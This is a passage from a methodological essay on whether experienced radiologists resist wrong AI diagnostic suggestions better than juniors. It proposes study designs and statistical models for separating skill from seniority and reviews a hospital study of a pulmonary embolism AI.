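Both papers try to predict a radiologist's net gain from the AI across all its predictions, most of which were good. In about 82% of the readings that Yu and colleagues analysed, the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' average. The claim that experience protects against automation bias is about the remaining readings, where the AI could do real harm.

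Readers with the same net gain can differ widely in how often they defer to the AI. In the simple model used earlier, a reader's true gain is q(b − a), where q is the deference rate, b is the AI's accuracy and a is the reader's. If the reader and the AI are equally accurate, the gain is zero whether the reader defers 10% of the time or 60%. A senior radiologist who resisted all advice, good and bad, could therefore have the same net gain as a junior who followed most of it.

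Yu and colleagues' figures show that a protective effect would be hard to detect this way. Suppose experienced radiologists lost only half as much as less experienced ones when the AI was more than 80 points wrong, and the groups were otherwise the same. Such readings were so rare that the groups' overall gains would differ by only about 0.02 points, while the standard error of the difference between the groups was about 0.24.

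Even if experience halved the harm from every prediction that was more than 20 points wrong, the overall gains would differ by only about 0.3 points. A study with this standard error would usually miss a difference of that size. The difference could also disappear if less experienced radiologists gained a little more from the good predictions.

Experienced radiologists could therefore still lose less when the AI is wrong, even though experience had no clear relationship with net gain. Neither paper tested this, because Martin's model has no term for experience, and Yu and colleagues analysed experience and AI error separately.

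## A study and a model that can separate the two

To find out whether senior readers resist wrong advice better than equally accurate juniors, researchers need to measure how accurate each reader is alone, how often they change correct answers without advice, and how often they change them after wrong advice. None of the experiments discussed so far appears to have measured all three in the same clinicians. A study with three blocks of cases could do so.

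### Three blocks of cases

The numbers of cases below are illustrative. They add up to 220 per reader, spread over several sessions.

| Block | Cases | What the reader does | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 120 | Answers once, without AI | Skill |
| Unaided rereads | 40 | Answers, looks again without advice, answers again | Spontaneous changes |
| Advised | 60 | Answers, sees the AI's suggestion, answers again | Helpful and harmful switches |

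The unaided block lets researchers compare juniors and seniors of similar skill. Its cases are separate from the advised ones, and this form of split sampling also prevents regression to the mean from creating a false relationship between skill and switching.

The rereads show how many correct answers a reader would have given up even without advice. The third chest X-ray design had no such rereads, so, as Martin notes, it combines the effect of access to the AI with the effect of a second look at the case. Researchers should mix the rereads with the advised cases, so that readers don't know whether advice is coming when they give their first answer.

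Repeating some of the 120 unaided cases weeks later would also help. Fontanari and Santos point out that we can't estimate measurement error from one measurement before a treatment and one after it. A second unaided session would show how much each reader's accuracy varies from day to day.

For every case in the advised block, researchers prepare a correct and a wrong suggestion and randomly choose which one each reader sees. The cases shown with wrong advice are therefore no harder, on average, than the others, unlike in the otitis media study.

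Invented errors may be easier to reject than real ones, because real errors probably occur more often on confusing cases. Researchers could instead run several AI systems on the same images and use their actual answers. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Decision-making*, 2022) produced three versions of an image classifier by training it for different lengths of time. Such systems will often disagree about an image, which would give researchers a real correct answer and a real wrong one.

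If a third of the suggestions are wrong, each reader sees 20 wrong suggestions. In those 20 cases, a reader with 85% accuracy will have about 17 correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change, and a reader with 60% accuracy will have about 12.

Giving a first answer might itself change how people use advice. Tejeda and colleagues tested this with online workers who identified objects in noisy photographs. One group of 60 saw the AI's answer with the photograph, and another group of 75 answered alone before seeing it. The first group averaged 57%, 62% and 68% accuracy with the three classifiers, and the second averaged 56%, 61% and 65%. The researchers did not consider this evidence of a difference. The result is only mildly reassuring for medicine, because the participants looked at everyday objects and learned the right answer after every photograph.

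Researchers should also record whether readers looked at the advice, because a reader who never saw a wrong suggestion has not resisted it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that people consult the AI's recommendation before deciding.

### Accurate juniors and less accurate seniors

If every senior in the study is more accurate than every junior, no analysis can reliably separate the effects of accuracy and seniority. The study needs some accurate juniors and some less accurate seniors.

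Choosing them with a short test is risky. In the earlier example, juniors average 75% and seniors 85%. If a junior scores 85% on 30 unaided cases and a senior scores 75%, our best estimates of their true accuracies, after allowing for regression to the mean, are 78.7% and 81.3%, so the senior is probably still the better reader. With the same scores on 120 cases, the estimates would be 82.0% and 78.0%. But only about one junior in 20 would score that high on 120 cases, so researchers would have to test many people to find a few.

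Recruiting by background may be easier. A trainee who reads chest scans every day may be as accurate on them as a consultant who mostly reads knees. Background does not depend on luck in a test, although daily practice with one kind of scan could also affect how people treat advice about it. Some hospitals may not need special recruitment, since junior and senior residents in the Singapore mammography study had almost the same unaided accuracy.

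### The joint model

The first part of the model describes the unaided answers:

logit P(correct) = skill of reader − difficulty of case.

Logit means log-odds, so this is the Rasch model described earlier. Similar models already exist in radiology. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* uses the Rasch model to estimate how hard individual X-rays are. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* treats each mammogram decision as the sum of a reader effect and a case effect, with separate effects for cancers and healthy breasts. Using separate effects for sick and healthy patients makes sense in any yes-or-no task, because a reader who rarely reports disease will do well on healthy patients and badly on sick ones.

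The second part describes harmful switches, so it uses only correct first answers that wrong advice contradicted:

logit P(switch) = a + g × skill + d × seniority + reader effect + case effect.

The coefficient g describes how switching changes with skill among readers of the same seniority. The coefficient d describes how it changes with seniority among equally skilled readers. If experience protects against automation bias, d should be negative. The reader effect accounts for other differences between readers, and the case effect accounts for differences in how tempting the wrong suggestions are.

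For example, skill could be measured in standard deviations from the average, with trainees coded as 0 and consultants as 1. If a is −0.85, a trainee of average skill makes a harmful switch 30% of the time.

| Reader | Only skill protects (g = −0.5, d = 0) | Only seniority protects (g = 0, d = −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee of average skill | 30% | 30% |
| Trainee one standard deviation above average | 21% | 30% |
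| Consultant of average skill | 30% | 21% |
| Consultant one standard deviation above average | 21% | 21% |

A study that compares only average trainees with highly skilled consultants will find 30% for the trainees and 21% for the consultants under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the study also needs to include skilled trainees and average consultants.

Researchers can fit the same equation to the unaided rereads, with separate coefficients. They can then subtract the predicted rate of change on rereads from the predicted rate after wrong advice to get the effect of the advice itself.

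Another version of the equation can describe helpful switches. Comparing the two values of d would show whether senior readers are reluctant to take any advice or are better than equally skilled juniors at judging it.

Fitting the equations for skill and switching together is best because it carries the uncertainty in each reader's accuracy through to g and d. A reader who gets 26 of 30 cases right has a measured accuracy of 87%, but a 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 70% to 95%. Entering 87% in the second equation as if it were exact ignores this uncertainty.

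Tejeda and colleagues built a model of this kind. It estimates people's skill and the images' difficulty from unaided answers, and uses both to infer how often people switch to the AI's answer. Their model has no term for seniority, but researchers could add one to the switching equation, along with a third equation:

skill = average + k × seniority + individual difference.

This equation matters because a joint model pulls uncertain skill estimates towards an average. If juniors and seniors share one average, the estimates will tend to be too low for seniors and too high for juniors, and some of that error will carry over into d. For example, the model would give about the same skill estimate to the junior and senior who both scored 80% in the earlier example.

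The reader effect may turn out to be large. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann used an item response model to study 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot. They found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. People who were better at working out what others know did better with the AI but not alone. A chatbot conversation is very different from a suggested diagnosis, but clinicians with the same skill and seniority may also differ a lot in how well they use advice.

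### When "equal accuracy" is not equal

Many researchers will use a simpler method and add each reader's unaided score to an ordinary regression. The estimate for seniority then still includes part of the effect of skill, a problem known as residual confounding.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem of controlling for a poorly measured confounder with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation with these ratings, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths 92% of the time.

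An unaided score on 30 cases is about as unreliable as those ratings, with a repeatability of 0.37 in the running example. With 120 cases, the variance due to luck falls from 42.5 to 10.6 while the variance of true accuracy stays at 25, so repeatability rises to 25 ÷ 35.6, or 0.70.

Suppose seniority has no effect of its own on harmful switches, but skill does. If r is the correlation between seniority and true skill and R is the repeatability of the unaided score, an ordinary linear regression will credit seniority with

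r(1 − R) ÷ (1 − r²R)

of the effect of skill, with both measured per standard deviation. The table uses r = 0.6. Its last three columns also assume a correlation of −0.5 between true skill and the harmful switch rate, and give the chance that the false effect of seniority will be statistically significant.

| Unaided cases | Repeatability | Skill effect credited to seniority | 40 readers | 100 readers | 200 readers |
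| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.37 | 44% | 25% | 56% | 86% |
| 120 | 0.70 | 24% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.91 | 8% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

The chance of a false finding should be 5% throughout. With 30 cases it is far higher, and recruiting more readers raises it further because the leftover effect of skill becomes easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern. In their calculations, false positives were usually most common when reliability was between 0.3 and 0.7, about the range covered by 30 to 120 cases here.

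Adjusting for a score from 30 cases may therefore make researchers too confident in the results of a large study. Without any adjustment, 60% of the skill effect in this example would be attributed to seniority, so adjusting for the score removes only about a quarter of the confounding.

For studies with just one score per person, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. If the researchers measured unaided accuracy and switching on different cases, a short formula gives the repeatability at which the apparent effect of seniority would disappear:

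R* = (correlation of accuracy with switching × correlation of accuracy with seniority) ÷ correlation of seniority with switching.

Suppose harmful switching correlates at −0.5 with measured accuracy and −0.4 with seniority, and accuracy and seniority correlate at 0.4. In an ordinary regression, seniority will appear to protect readers. But R* is 0.5, so seniority gives no protection if repeatability is 0.5, and seniors are more susceptible than equally skilled juniors if it is lower. If repeatability is 0.70, some protection remains.

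### How overlap increases the number of readers

Even with perfect skill scores, correlation between skill and seniority makes both effects harder to estimate. Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*, give the variance inflation factor:

1 ÷ (1 − r²).

The variance of each estimate grows by this factor, and so does the number of readers the study needs. The table applies it to the earlier figures of 47 readers for an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.4 and 85 readers for one equivalent to 0.3.

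| Correlation of skill and seniority | Variance inflation | Readers for an effect of 0.4 | Readers for an effect of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 47 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 73 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | about 250 | about 450 |

These are minimums, since they assume an exact measure of skill. If the correlation between skill and seniority were 0.9, a study would need more readers than the 227 in the largest chest X-ray experiment. It would be much cheaper to recruit readers whose skill doesn't closely follow their seniority.

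A noisy skill score can hide how strongly experience and skill are correlated. If the true correlation is 0.9 and each reader's score comes from 30 cases, the measured correlation will be only about 0.55, and the variance inflation factor will appear to be 1.4 instead of 5.3. An ordinary regression then looks precise because it has not fully adjusted for skill.

### Agreement with AI in a working hospital

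Hospitals that use AI have far more cases than any experiment, and their radiologists are treating real patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A US hospital system introduced the AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers compared its output with reports by 169 radiologists on 53,880 CT scans, and had data on experience for 146 of the radiologists.

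| Years since medical school | Radiologists | Agreed when AI found a clot | Agreed when AI found none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 39 | 83.4% | 95.6% |
| 6–10 | 37 | 87.2% | 96.8% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 85.1% | 98.6% |
| 21 or more | 37 | 80.6% | 98.1% |

There was no significant trend with experience in either column. When the AI found a clot, agreement fell by 0.18 percentage points per year of experience (p = 0.242). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.12 points per year, so clinicians with 20 more years of experience might agree with the AI anywhere from about 10 points less often to 2 points more often.

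The comparison is less precise than one might expect from 53,880 scans. The least experienced group read 2,069 of them, or about 53 per radiologist. The AI flagged about 11% of scans overall, so each of these radiologists probably saw only about six flags, yet the analysis gives every radiologist equal weight.

The more serious limitation is that the study has no independent diagnosis, so it measures radiologists' agreement with the AI but not their accuracy. When a radiologist rejects a flag, we don't know whether the flag was correct. Suppose 88% of flags are correct. A radiologist who accepts 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones will agree with the AI 86% of the time. A radiologist who accepts 90% of the correct flags and 57% of the wrong ones will also agree with it 86% of the time. The second is nearly three times as likely to accept a wrong flag, but both have the same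 agreement rate in the table.

Follow-up scans don't solve this. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined patients who had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on 31% of the later scans, and neither found one on 65%. These percentages appear to come from only 26 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans, so a later scan doesn't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right the first time.

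We also don't know what the radiologists would have concluded alone. They had usually opened the scan before the AI's alert arrived, but the data don't include any diagnosis they had made by then. The typical radiologist hovered over the AI's key image for only about a third of alerts, so some agreement probably came from radiologists who reached the same diagnosis without examining the AI's evidence. Residents or fellows wrote preliminary reports on some scans, so a senior radiologist's agreement could partly reflect a junior colleague's reading.

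Disagreement with the AI's positive findings fell from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. The researchers say this could be automation bias or useful learning about the AI's accuracy. The same uncertainty applies to any difference between juniors and seniors.

Radiologists' accuracy before the AI was introduced could serve as a baseline for those who also worked afterward. Of the 389 radiologists in the study, 309 worked in the earlier period and 187 in the later one, so about 107 worked in both. But so far the study reports only how often radiologists diagnosed clots in the earlier period, not how often they were right. That rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a radiologist who diagnoses clots in 10% of patients may be diagnosing the wrong patients.

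An expert panel could reread a sample of the earlier scans to measure each radiologist's unaided accuracy. The hospital could also run the AI on the earlier scans to find out how often radiologists agreed with it before they could see its answers. Researchers would still have to allow for changes in the mix of patients, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effect on radiologists' skill.

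### What to report and what to salvage

A reader study should publish a row of data for each reader, with counts as well as percentages:

- years in practice, grade, specialty and recent experience with similar cases;
- unaided cases read and answered correctly, separately for patients with and without the disease;
- correct answers reread without advice, and how many the reader changed;
- correct first answers contradicted by wrong advice, and the number of harmful switches;
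- wrong first answers followed by correct advice, and the number of helpful switches.

Anonymous data on every answer would be better still, because researchers need them for split sampling, the joint model and reanalyses such as Martin's.

Some published studies report accuracy with correct and wrong advice but have no unaided arm. On its own, accuracy with wrong advice is consistent with a wide range of deference rates. In the Cologne experiment, the range is 0 to 80% for inexperienced readers and 0 to 55% for very experienced ones.

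The gap between the two scores is more useful if researchers assigned correct and wrong advice to cases at random. Unaided accuracy, p, is then the same on average for both kinds of advice, and

gap = (1 − p) × deference to correct advice + p × deference to wrong advice.

The gap is therefore an average of the two deference rates, and skill affects only their weights. With the rates from the laryngeal study (39% for correct advice and 30% for wrong), raising p from 50% to 80% lowers the gap only from 35 to 32 points. If the gap differed by much more than this between juniors and seniors, that would suggest that their deference rates differ, but it would not show whether seniority or skill was the cause.

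The formula does not strictly apply to the gaps of 60 and 37 points in the Cologne experiment, because the correct and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms.

The Cologne researchers could still measure the missing baseline by asking the original 27 radiologists to reread, without AI, the 12 mammograms that had come with wrong AI suggestions. The radiologists have more experience now, so their scores would probably overstate how accurate they were at the time. Testing new readers with the same experience as the original groups would avoid this problem, but would provide only an average baseline for each group.
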